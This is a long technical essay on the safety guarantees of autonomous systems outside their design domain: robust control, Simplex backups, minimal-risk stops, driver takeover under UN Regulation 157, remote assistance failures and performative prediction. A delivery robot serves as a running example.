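Robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to tolerate errors in their models, offers guarantees built to cover small departures from their domain. Under these guarantees, if the assumptions are violated by a bounded amount, the system's deviation from its specification is also bounded.

Take the robot's steering. Ten times a second, the robot measures how far it is from the middle of its path and corrects a fifth of the error. Meanwhile wind and bumps push it sideways by up to δ. If xₖ is the distance from the middle at step k and wₖ is the push, then

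xₖ₊₁ = 0.8·xₖ + wₖ, with |wₖ| ≤ δ

Each push shrinks to 0.8 of its size at the next step, to 0.64 at the one after, and so on. The effects of all past pushes therefore add up to at most δ(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5δ, which gives

|xₖ| ≤ 0.8ᵏ·|x₀| + 5δ

The first term is what remains of the starting error, and it soon fades. Control engineers call this property input-to-state stability.

Suppose the specification allows the robot to stray 10 cm, and the proof assumes pushes of at most 2 cm. If the robot starts in the middle, it stays within 10 cm. A gale that pushes it 3 cm at a time violates the assumption, but the same formula still guarantees that the robot stays within 15 cm. Each extra centimetre of push adds at most 5 cm to how far the robot can stray.

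However, this bound holds only if steering still corrects a fifth of the error at each step. If the wheels lose their grip and steering corrects nothing, pushes of 2 cm can add up to 2 m in ten seconds. A robust guarantee weakens gradually only under changes in the quantities that its designers allowed to vary.

The wording of the specification matters too. "Never hits a stationary obstacle" is either true or false, and at 12 m/s it becomes false once friction drops below about 0.386. But at a friction of 0.38 the robot hits the obstacle at only 1.5 m/s, roughly walking pace. The braking formula gives the speed at impact, u, for an obstacle that comes into view at 25 m:

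u² ≈ 373 × (0.386 − μ)

The impact energy is proportional to u², so it increases linearly with the shortfall in friction. The company could therefore promise a limit on impact energy for each level of friction. On a slightly slippery road, this would be more useful than a no-collision promise that no longer applies.

The discount of (1 − ε)ⁿ that Dalrymple and colleagues propose also weakens the guarantee gradually, but it does so by lowering the probability that the proof still applies. It does not limit the harm once the proof no longer applies.

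### A smaller guarantee for a wider domain

Engineers can also prove a weaker specification under weaker assumptions. In their driving example, Dalrymple and colleagues want the system to meet a full specification in a listed set of scenarios and a smaller "core" safety specification outside them. A backup system, whose world model assumes less about the surroundings, maintains the core. There can be several levels of backup. The full specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority, so one natural choice for the core would be the highest-priority rules.

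For the delivery robot, two levels might look like this:

| | Full guarantee | Core guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest friction | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Top speed | 12 m/s | 6 m/s |
| Longest stopping distance | 20.7 m | 21.3 m |
| Specification | no collisions with stationary obstacles, and parcels arrive on time | no collisions with stationary obstacles |

At 6 m/s, the robot can stop within its sensor range even on a very slippery road. It may arrive late, but this doesn't affect safety. The core guarantee still does not hold on wet ice with a friction coefficient of 0.05, where the robot would need 39.7 m to stop.

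When the robot reaches frost at 12 m/s, neither guarantee holds at first, because it's going too fast for the core guarantee and the road is too slippery for the full one. At a friction of 0.3, it travels 6 m before its brakes act and another 18 m while it slows to 6 m/s, so it has neither guarantee for 24 m, or about two and a half seconds.

The robot is in less danger once it is braking as hard as the frost allows. It can then stop from 12 m/s in 24.5 m, so it would avoid an obstacle that came into view at 25 m. The engineers could prove this as a third guarantee, for the transition. That guarantee would not cover the 6 m the robot travels before the brakes act, which only an earlier alarm or a lower speed can address.

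A nested design needs a proof for each level and another for the transition between levels. Without the transition proof, a company might show a regulator correct proofs for two levels and still have a robot that crashes while switching between them.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for switching to a backup is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues introduced in the 1990s to test new, complex controllers safely. Sha set out the general idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Foo's slides, which share the 2001 paper's title, summarise its finding that spreading development effort over several different versions of a program can make a system more or less reliable. Having a simple, reliable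 core that can perform the critical functions matters more.

Sha illustrated this with sorting. A fast, complicated program sorts a list, and a simple check looks at the result. If the check fails, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list again. The final list is always in order, whatever errors the fast program makes.

A moving robot is harder, because it may be too late to brake by the time a check fails. Simplex therefore has to switch to the backup controller while that controller can still recover. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, explain that engineers find this limit by estimating the backup controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which it is certain to return the system to a stable state. A monitor hands over control before the high-performance controller takes the system out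 of that region. For simple systems, standard methods give an estimate that always lies inside the true region, so any error is on the cautious side.

Nesti and colleagues used this method for a pendulum that a neural network balances on a rotating arm. They also used it for a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. Equations covering every unsafe situation were too hard to write for the rover, so they set limits on quantities such as its speed and its distance from obstacles. The backup prevented failures by the neural network in both systems. They ran the network and the backup in isolated parts of the same chip so that a crash or a hack in the network's software would not disable the backup.

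### Black-box Simplex

The original design needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe in advance, and this is often difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking the backup's plans during operation. At each step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds a plan for recovering after that command, such as braking to a stop.
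3. A decision module simulates the whole sequence in the world model.
4. If the sequence is safe now and for ever after, the system carries out the command and stores the recovery plan.
5. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the system follows the recovery plan it stored earlier.

If the system starts with a safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one, the system always has a safe plan to follow. The proof is a short induction on the steps and holds whatever the two controllers do. The main controller's command can be poor as long as the system can recover from it.

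A decision module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, even though the robot would never leave the depot. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which states conditions under which the main controller keeps control throughout. The main controller's commands must always be recoverable, the backup must find a recovery plan whenever one exists, and the module must accept every safe plan.

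The design was tested on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards one another across a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, the original system let two come within 175 feet of each other, below the 500-foot limit for a near collision. The black-box version had to keep the three at least 1,500 feet apart, and the smallest distance was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet.

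Half a foot is enough in a simulation where the aircraft behave exactly as the decision module predicts. The method assumes an accurate model, and real aircraft would not match the predictions exactly. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider this assumption too burdensome, because traditional control theory also needs an accurate model. That is a fair comparison of methods, but the assumption means that Simplex protects against a bad controller much better than against a bad world model. If the delivery robot's decision module assumes a friction coefficient of 0.5, it will approve braking plans that fail on frost.

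The module can allow for errors up to a stated size. In a test with seven simulated robots, Mehmood and colleagues added small disturbances at every step and had the module calculate all the positions the robots might reach, which took about two milliseconds. For the delivery robot, the equivalent is to check each plan against the lowest friction that might suddenly occur, which means driving more slowly. To recover from a sudden drop to 0.3, the robot must keep to its frost limit of 10.7 m/s even on dry roads. For a drop to 0.1, the limit is about 6.5 m/s, and the company might as well use the core guarantee all year.

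Designers of any system with nested guarantees face this choice. They can keep the system always ready for a sudden exit from its domain, which lowers its performance inside the domain, or they can let it use the whole domain and accept a gap in its guarantees when it leaves.

### What a backup saved in a traffic simulation

*RADICS*, a 2021 paper by Wheatman, Chen and colleagues, measured what a backup preserves when an AI system meets unfamiliar conditions. In the simulation, an AI controlled the traffic lights on a small grid of streets. During training, 500 vehicles an hour entered from each of eight directions. During the test, traffic from seven of them dropped to 100 an hour for five minutes, then returned to normal. The backup was a simple timer. One version of the system switched to the timer when average speed fell below 4 m/s. Another also switched when a simulation of the next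 100 seconds predicted such a fall.

The average speeds, in m/s, were:

| Controller | Familiar traffic | Unfamiliar traffic | Familiar traffic again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer only | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 |
| AI only | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 |
| AI, with a switch when traffic slows | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 |
| AI, with a switch on predictions too | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 |

The unfamiliar traffic was lighter than in training, so an ODD of "up to 500 vehicles an hour from each direction" would have included it. The backup recovered much of the lost speed but not all, because the AI had already caused some congestion by the time the timer took over. Without a backup, the AI was still performing badly after the traffic returned to normal.

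Slow traffic is a mild failure that leaves time to react. Wheatman and colleagues write that their method only works where no single decision can cause total failure, which probably rules out self-driving cars. Black-box Simplex can in principle handle such decisions because it checks each command before carrying it out, but that check depends on the world model correctly predicting which commands would cause total failure.

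Many systems have more than one part that could need a backup. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines Simplex with a contract for each component, which states what the component may assume about the others and what it must guarantee. This makes it easier to tell which assumption has failed and which guarantees depended on it.

### When stopping is dangerous

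A recovery plan in black-box Simplex has to end in a state that is safe for ever. Mehmood and colleagues note that where stopping counts as safe, the system can remain stopped. A fixed-wing aircraft can't do that, so their simulated F-16s start with a plan to circle for ever. The plan doesn't account for fuel running out, as it would in a real aircraft.

For road vehicles, the equivalent is the minimal risk condition, a stable state, such as being stopped out of traffic, that a vehicle tries to reach when it cannot continue its trip. *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists three kinds of reason for doing so: faults, reaching the edge of the ODD, and unexpected events. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) notes that the idea rests on the assumption that less motion means less risk.

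That assumption often fails on a motorway. *Automated vehicles* notes that stopping in a traffic lane there is usually not considered safe, and that the hard shoulder usually involves the least risk. Suppose thick fog takes an automated car out of its ODD and it stops in its lane, where drivers behind can see only 100 m ahead because of the same fog. One of them is travelling at 31 m/s (112 km/h), takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes with a friction coefficient of 0.5. That driver needs 144 m to stop, and so hits the stationary car at about 21 m/s (75 km/h).

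A proof may not reveal this danger. The delivery robot meets its core specification when it stops on a tram line, because it will never hit a stationary obstacle. It even meets the specification that Mitsch and colleagues proved for moving obstacles, which requires that the robot never be moving when a collision happens. A core specification for a street therefore has to include where the robot may stop.

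*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) makes a similar point about the manoeuvre that leads to a stop. A manoeuvre that ignores the surroundings may end safely by chance, but it shouldn't be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. This is hard to design for, because the vehicle needs to sense its surroundings well to choose a good place to stop, and it may be stopping because of poor visibility or a broken sensor.

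The equipment a vehicle needs after a fault therefore depends on what it has to do next. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) distinguishes between continuing to drive with reduced ability and only making a minimal risk manoeuvre. It also points out that a vehicle can still see well overall but not in one direction. A car that has lost its view to the right can brake in its lane but can't safely pull over to the right.

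Ferreira and Fallahi cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that the timing of the manoeuvre and the choice of how to stop both affect safety after a fault. As a rough example, suppose the delivery robot is outside its ODD and the nearest lay-by is 200 m ahead. It can drive there at 6 m/s in 33 seconds, or stop in the lane and wait 20 minutes for someone to collect it. If the lay-by is safe, driving on is better unless each second of driving is more than 36 times as risky as a second of standing in the lane. If help is only a minute away, the threshold falls to 1.8 times.

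These risks are hard to estimate on the spot, and they depend on why the robot left its domain. A robot with worn tyres can probably drive slowly to the lay-by, but Waymo's car in San Antonio drove into a flood when it slowed down and carried on.

### Whether a guarantee makes monitoring pointless

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, defended its approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and recommended using monitors and backups. In the comments, one critic called monitoring an excellent idea but added that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The critic is evidently Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool and turned down an offer to co-author the Dalrymple paper. A reply calls the commenter "Zac", and the comment mentions the offer.

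Taken literally, the objection is wrong about conditional guarantees. The robot's proof establishes what happens if friction is at least 0.5, and the monitor checks whether it is. Someone can be certain of the proof without knowing whether there is frost on the road. The proof also makes monitoring more useful by identifying the few quantities that matter.

But the objection is fair about the word "guarantee". In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk given a few months earlier, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued that a proof about a world model leaves the original problem unsolved, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. People who hear "guaranteed safe" are likely to assume that the guarantee covers the street itself, not just a model of it. Another commenter, who works on the approach and sees it as one imperfect layer of protection among several, conceded that this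 would make the name a misnomer. Ammann concludes that the approach does not promise "100% safety".

Everyday guarantees have conditions too. A phone's guarantee may exclude water damage, and few people feel misled by that. But its owner can read the conditions and keep the phone dry. A pedestrian who steps out in front of the delivery robot doesn't know that its safety proof depends on friction, and couldn't do anything about the friction anyway.

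The pedestrian needs a figure that covers the monitor and the backup as well as the proof. In the earlier example, the robot left its domain once every 1,000 hours, and its monitor and backup together handled 85.5% of exits properly, so it would mishandle an exit about once every 6,900 hours. Most of those exits would be harmless. The figure is an estimate from testing, and no theorem makes it more certain. A company that advertises its proof should publish this figure alongside it.

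## Handing control to a human at the edge of the domain

The delivery robot has nobody on board, so its backup has to be another controller. In a car, the backup can be the person in the driver's seat. People can often drive in conditions that engineers left out of the ODD, such as frost and fog. But a guarantee that relies on a person needs the further premise that this person will take over in time and then drive safely.

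### Level 3 and Level 4

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the system does all the driving inside its ODD. The driver may look away, to watch a film for example, but may not sleep, because they must take over when the system requests it. SAE calls this person the fallback-ready user. At Level 4, the system reaches a minimal risk condition without anyone's help, so everyone on board may sleep.

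A Level 3 car and a Level 4 car may drive identically on a clear motorway. They differ when something goes wrong or the ODD ends, because the Level 3 car then depends on someone who may not have looked at the road for half an hour. The FIA, a federation of motoring clubs, responded to the global rules of June 2026 in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. It wants every country's rules to give this "fallback user" the same role, and opposes shifting responsibility to users while the system is driving.

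### The transition demand in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without the driver's input. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a request called a transition demand.

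The timing of the demand depends on the reason for it. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the system must issue the demand early enough that the car could stop before the event if the driver did nothing. For an unplanned event, such as bad weather, roadworks or missing lane markings, it must issue the demand when it detects the event. It must also issue the demand immediately for most failures, or if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

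The system keeps driving while it demands that the driver take over. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it. It must step up the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre to bring the car to a standstill, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. At 130 km/h the car covers 361 m in those 10 seconds. The regulation sets a target of at most 4 m/s² for braking during the manoeuvre, and stopping at that rate takes another 163 m and 9 seconds. If the car holds its speed until the manoeuvre starts and then stops in its lane, the demand therefore has to begin at least 524 m before the end of the motorway.

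The main exception is a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, such as power loss or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, after which the manoeuvre may start at once. The system must also brake or swerve when a collision is imminent, whether or not a demand is in progress.

These rules come from the version that took effect in January 2023. The United Nations treaty record lists further amendments up to January 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* describes the latest adopted supplement as a change to terminology and lane-change rules, and its summaries of the two earlier supplements don't mention the 10 seconds either.

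The driver doesn't always get 10 seconds of safe driving to respond. If the car detects fog 200 m ahead and holds 130 km/h, it enters the fog after 5.5 seconds. If fog is outside its ODD, the system then drives without a guarantee for at least another 4.5 seconds. A manufacturer could avoid this by making the system brake sharply or sound the alarm earlier, but a larger margin reduces the conditions in which the system can operate. With a fallback of 19 seconds instead of 2, the delivery robot's trip level for friction would rise from 0.70 to 1.55, which no ordinary road could meet.

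The system must also check that the driver is available. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. If a manufacturer used both allowances in full, a driver who fainted would be at the wheel for 55 seconds before the car began its manoeuvre, and at top speed the car would travel 2 km in that time. That may be safe well inside the ODD, but the driver could not take over at any point during those 55 seconds.

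### How long people take

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control when nothing is urgent. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they tested 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 800 m in the longest of those times. In their abstract, Eriksson and Stanton criticise other researchers for designing handovers around the mean or median driver.

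Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies reported 520 averages, one for each experimental condition, and these ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. The differences between conditions were large compared with that mean:

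| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic, compared with none | +0.49 s |
| Second takeover in the experiment, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert with sound, compared with a visual alert only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound rest on five or fewer studies each.

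The mean of 2.72 seconds is well below the limit of 10 seconds, but it is an average of averages. Martens and Zhang point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions come from the outliers. Zhang and colleagues also found that times varied more in conditions with slower averages, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. A condition that slows the average driver therefore tends to slow the slowest drivers even more.

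Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and likewise found that takeover times are usually skewed, with a long tail of slow drivers. Older drivers who had been reading, one group in the review, took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. About 0.1% of them would take more than 10 seconds if their times followed a symmetrical bell curve, but 1.2% would if the times followed a log-normal curve, a common skewed shape. Both curves have the same mean and standard deviation, so a company that reported only those two numbers could be wrong by a factor of twelve about the share of drivers who take that long.

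Some of the slow times may reflect drivers who saw no need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues cite Eriksson and Stanton's own review of 25 earlier studies, in which drivers given 3 seconds took over in 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers given 7 seconds took 3.04. So the driver who took 25.7 seconds in the simulator might have been able to respond within 10. But a short average from an emergency test is a poor guide to how quickly drivers take over on a calm motorway, where they may finish a text message before looking up.

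The meta-analysis is also open to doubt because only 5 of its 129 studies used a real car rather than a simulator. Liang and colleagues calculate a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 real takeovers that four manufacturers recorded, less than half the mean in the meta-analysis. The manufacturers' test drivers were probably faster because they were trained and paid to watch the road, so their times offer little reassurance about someone watching a film.

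### Touching the controls and driving well

Liang and colleagues note that researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some count it from when the driver's hands reach the wheel, and others from the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Drivers take about the same time to put their hands on the wheel in different situations, possibly because they do it by reflex, so that time is a poor measure of whether they have understood the situation on the road.

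Drivers still need time to steady the car after their first deliberate input. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to Manual* that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over before their steering settled. A car at 130 km/h travels well over a kilometre in that time. Zhang and colleagues did not cover this period because they studied how fast people take over, not how well.

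Liang and colleagues report that drivers given short deadlines take over quickly but control the car poorly, partly because they overreact. More time improves control up to a point, but if the request comes very early, the driver sees nothing wrong and may treat it as a false alarm. The researchers therefore propose that the car predict how long its current driver will need and add a buffer. This is sensible for typical drivers, but the dangerous cases are those where the prediction is wrong, for instance because a driver looks alert but is thinking about something else.

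Regulation 157 lets the system switch off during a transition demand once it detects that the driver has taken hold of the wheel and is attentive. The regulation allows steering assistance that gradually decreases afterwards, and it requires automatic emergency braking to stay on. But the system doesn't have to wait until the driver is steering steadily before it gives up control.

### Bainbridge's ironies

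The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why this kind of backup tends to be weak. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* was mostly about operators of industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they understand well enough. They leave the rest to the operator, who therefore gets the hardest cases.

An operator who has to take over at the edge of the domain is badly prepared to do so. Manual skills decline without use, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. An operator who steps in during an emergency must also first work out what the plant has been doing for the past hour, which someone controlling it by hand would already know. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. The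 operator can't keep watching closely in the meantime either, since experiments had shown that even motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

Better automation makes it harder for operators to take over, because they get less practice. An operator whose system needs help only once in ten years gets none. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggested simulators and short, regular periods of manual control, but warned that simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults.

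The first users of Level 3 cars have years of ordinary driving experience. Someone who learns to drive in one may have very little, but would still receive the transition demand when fog sets in. Takeover studies can't yet measure how well such drivers take over, because nearly all their participants learned to drive without automation.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot needs reliable airspeed data, so it disconnected. The aircraft had left the autopilot's operating domain, and the system correctly detected this.

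The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. They had no transition period. The aircraft was still flying level, and holding a suitable pitch and engine power would have kept it safe until the probes cleared, which took about a minute. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, so its wings no longer produced enough lift. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly normally. It hit the Atlantic about four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

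The details match Bainbridge's argument closely. The BEA found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there, and thought startle explained much of the excessive pulling on the controls. They had little practice because the automation had flown nearly every minute at that altitude, and it handed them control just when the instruments disagreed. They also took over an aircraft that could now stall, because the flight computers normally prevent a stall but drop this protection when the airspeed is unreliable.

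The stall warning then misled them further. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but stopped when the aircraft became so slow that the computers treated the readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed rose and the warning came back.

Pilots can handle the loss of airspeed readings at altitude, and other crews had done so safely before Air France 447. On those flights and on Air France 447, the pilot took the controls within seconds, so a study that measured only takeover time would have counted all of them as successes.

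### Remote assistance

Robotaxis have no fallback-ready user on board, but many get help from staff in an office. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains that Waymo's remote staff answer questions from the cars, but the car still does the driving. If nobody answers, the car can usually wait, so a slow reply seems much less dangerous than a slow takeover on a motorway.

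On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it's safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service and had the cars pull over before returning them to their depots in waves.

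The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo told a hearing that the surge had also slowed its answers to the hotline for emergency crews. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

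Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark signals, so by its own account the lights were within the ODD. Another assumption failed, namely that a person would answer quickly. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

A well-staffed office can fail this way. Suppose each of the delivery company's 1,000 robots requests help about once every 100 minutes, and each request takes an assistant one minute. On average, about ten assistants are then busy. If the requests are independent, the number is rarely far from ten, and with 20 assistants fewer than one request in 200 has to wait.

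Now a power cut affects 300 of the robots, and each needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. Answering every request promptly would keep about 57 assistants busy. With only 20, the queue grows until each request waits about 15 minutes. Only about 70 of the 300 are then moving at any moment, and the rest are stopped in the street. Robots elsewhere in the city wait just as long if they share the queue. Staffing for twice the average demand protects only against chance variation between independent requests, and a power cut makes the requests depend on one cause.

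Extra staff on call could help if they arrived before the queue built up. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of requests, by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This eases the bottleneck, but it also means that people check fewer of the cars' decisions. Whether that is safe depends on how often the assistants had been correcting the cars, which Waymo's account doesn't include. In the Insurance Journal article, Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues that the power cut shows a need to regulate how robotaxi operators use remote assistance.

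### What has to be shown about the human

A guarantee can include a handover only if its premise covers every step. The system has to detect early enough that it is about to leave its domain, and it has to remain safe until the person takes over. The person has to respond before a deadline and then drive safely in conditions the system couldn't handle. Evidence about ordinary drivers on clear roads doesn't show that people can do this, because frost also makes driving harder for them.

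The evidence on response times would also have to cover slow drivers. To be 95% confident that at most one driver in 1,000 misses the 10-second deadline, a company would need about 3,000 trials with no misses. Each trial would need a new person, since people are about a second faster the second time, so the company would need nearly two-thirds as many participants as all 129 studies in the meta-analysis combined. The participants would also have to include the older, tired and distracted people who will buy the car.

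Response time matters less if the car stops by itself when the driver does nothing. But this backup doesn't help a driver who takes the wheel promptly and then steers badly, because taking over switches it off. Suppose that out of 1,000 demands, 12 go unanswered and 5% of the resulting automatic stops end badly, while 2% of the 988 takeovers do. These percentages are invented, but with them the unanswered demands lead to fewer than one bad outcome and the takeovers to about 20. A manufacturer with these results should focus on how well people drive after taking over, and perhaps keep the system in control until they are steering steadily.

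For remote assistance, the company has to show how long a request waits when one event affects much of the fleet at once. Its specification also has to cover where a vehicle waits if nobody answers, for the same reason that the delivery robot's specification had to rule out stopping on a tram line.

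## When the AI system or an adversary changes the conditions

Frost forms on a street whether or not the delivery robot uses it, so the company can use weather records to estimate fairly well how often frost will take the robot outside its validity envelope. Other conditions outside the envelope arise because the robot is there, and records from before it went into service are a poor guide to how often those will occur.

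### Four causes of an exit

| Cause | Example | How well past frequencies predict it |
|---|---|---|
| The world | frost forms overnight | fairly well, in a stable climate |
| The robot's own actions | repeated hard stops overheat the brakes | well, until its software or routes change |
| People adapting to it | pedestrians learn that it always stops, and step out closer to it | badly, while people are still learning |
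| An attacker | someone pours diesel on the road | hardly at all |

Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of people adapting to an AI system. If an automated car drives a million miles without a test driver having to step in, its failure rate in the same operating domain is probably below one per million miles. But human drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars once they are used to them, and the estimate might then no longer be true. If a company expands its fleet because the test went well, drivers have more opportunity to get used to the cars.

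They add that using powerful AI is itself likely to create new situations, so developers should assume that conditions will shift. This is more demanding than watching for a shift, because a developer who assumes one has to say in advance how far conditions can change before the guarantee no longer holds.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work, because people act on an authoritative forecast, which changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives traffic as a modern example. If an app predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to that road and make it busy.

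Perdomo and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction. In their framework, deploying a model with parameters θ produces a distribution of data P(θ), which depends on θ because people respond to the model. A model θ* is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it produces itself:

θ* minimises Risk(θ, P(θ*)) over all θ

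where Risk is the average prediction error. A company that deploys a stable model, collects new data and retrains gets the same model back.

Suppose the delivery robot predicts how far ahead of it people will step off the kerb. The closer it expects them to be, the more readily it gives way, and people notice and step out closer still. If the robot predicts a distance of θ metres, the true average becomes 8 + 0.6θ. Before the robot went into service, the average was 40 m. With monthly retraining, the prediction falls to 32 m, then 27.2, 24.3 and 22.6, and approaches 20 m, where it is correct because 8 + 0.6 × 20 = 20.

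Perdomo and colleagues proved when this kind of retraining settles down. It converges to a single stable point if

s < γ / β

Here s limits how much the data shift when the parameters change, β limits how much a change in the data changes the slope of the loss, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most sβ/γ. For the robot, s is 0.6, and β and γ are both 1 when the loss is half the squared error, which matches the figures above. If people reacted twice as strongly, s would be 1.2, and each retraining would increase the prediction's distance from the stable point by a fifth.

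Neural networks generally lack the curvature that the theorem needs, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that retraining may fail to converge if any one of its conditions is missing.

Stability is also weak evidence of safety. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the robot needs 20.7 m to stop from its top speed. At the stable point, it therefore could not stop in time for the average pedestrian, even though it predicts the average perfectly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected at one never contradict the model. For example, if the company's robots never sound a horn, the company would not learn from its logs that people keep their distance from a robot that does.

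The same problem arises for a system that chooses actions. *Performative reinforcement learning* means training such a system when its own policy changes how its surroundings behave. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier work used repeated retraining to find stable policies, which are not necessarily the best ones. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the original convergence result also required the surroundings to respond only mildly to a change of policy.

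A limit that leaves room for people to adapt probably protects a proof better. If the company assumes only that nobody steps out less than 10 m ahead, the robot has to keep below about 7.7 m/s on the same road. The proof then still holds after any change in habits that keeps to the 10 m minimum, and the company doesn't have to predict the change.

### Why planners find a model's mistakes

Many AI systems choose actions by using a world model to search for the plan with the best predicted result. A plan can have a good predicted result because it is good or because the model overestimates it, and the search favours both kinds.

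Suppose the robot's planner compares 100 plans by how much spare distance each leaves in an emergency stop. Ninety use familiar streets and actually leave 4 m, and the model's estimates for them are typically off by 0.1 m. The other ten use streets the company has barely tested. They actually leave only 2 m, and the estimates are typically off by 3 m, as often too low as too high. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best-looking familiar plan appears to leave about 4.25 m, and about 92% of the time at least one of the ten unfamiliar plans appears to leave more.

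So the planner nearly always picks an unfamiliar street, though such streets are worse and make up a tenth of the choices. Even if every unfamiliar plan really ended in a collision one metre before the car would have stopped, the planner would still pick one about a third of the time. This happens even though the planner isn't designed to favour danger or novelty, because large errors are more likely to produce the highest estimate, and models tend to have their largest errors near or beyond the edge of their domain of validity.

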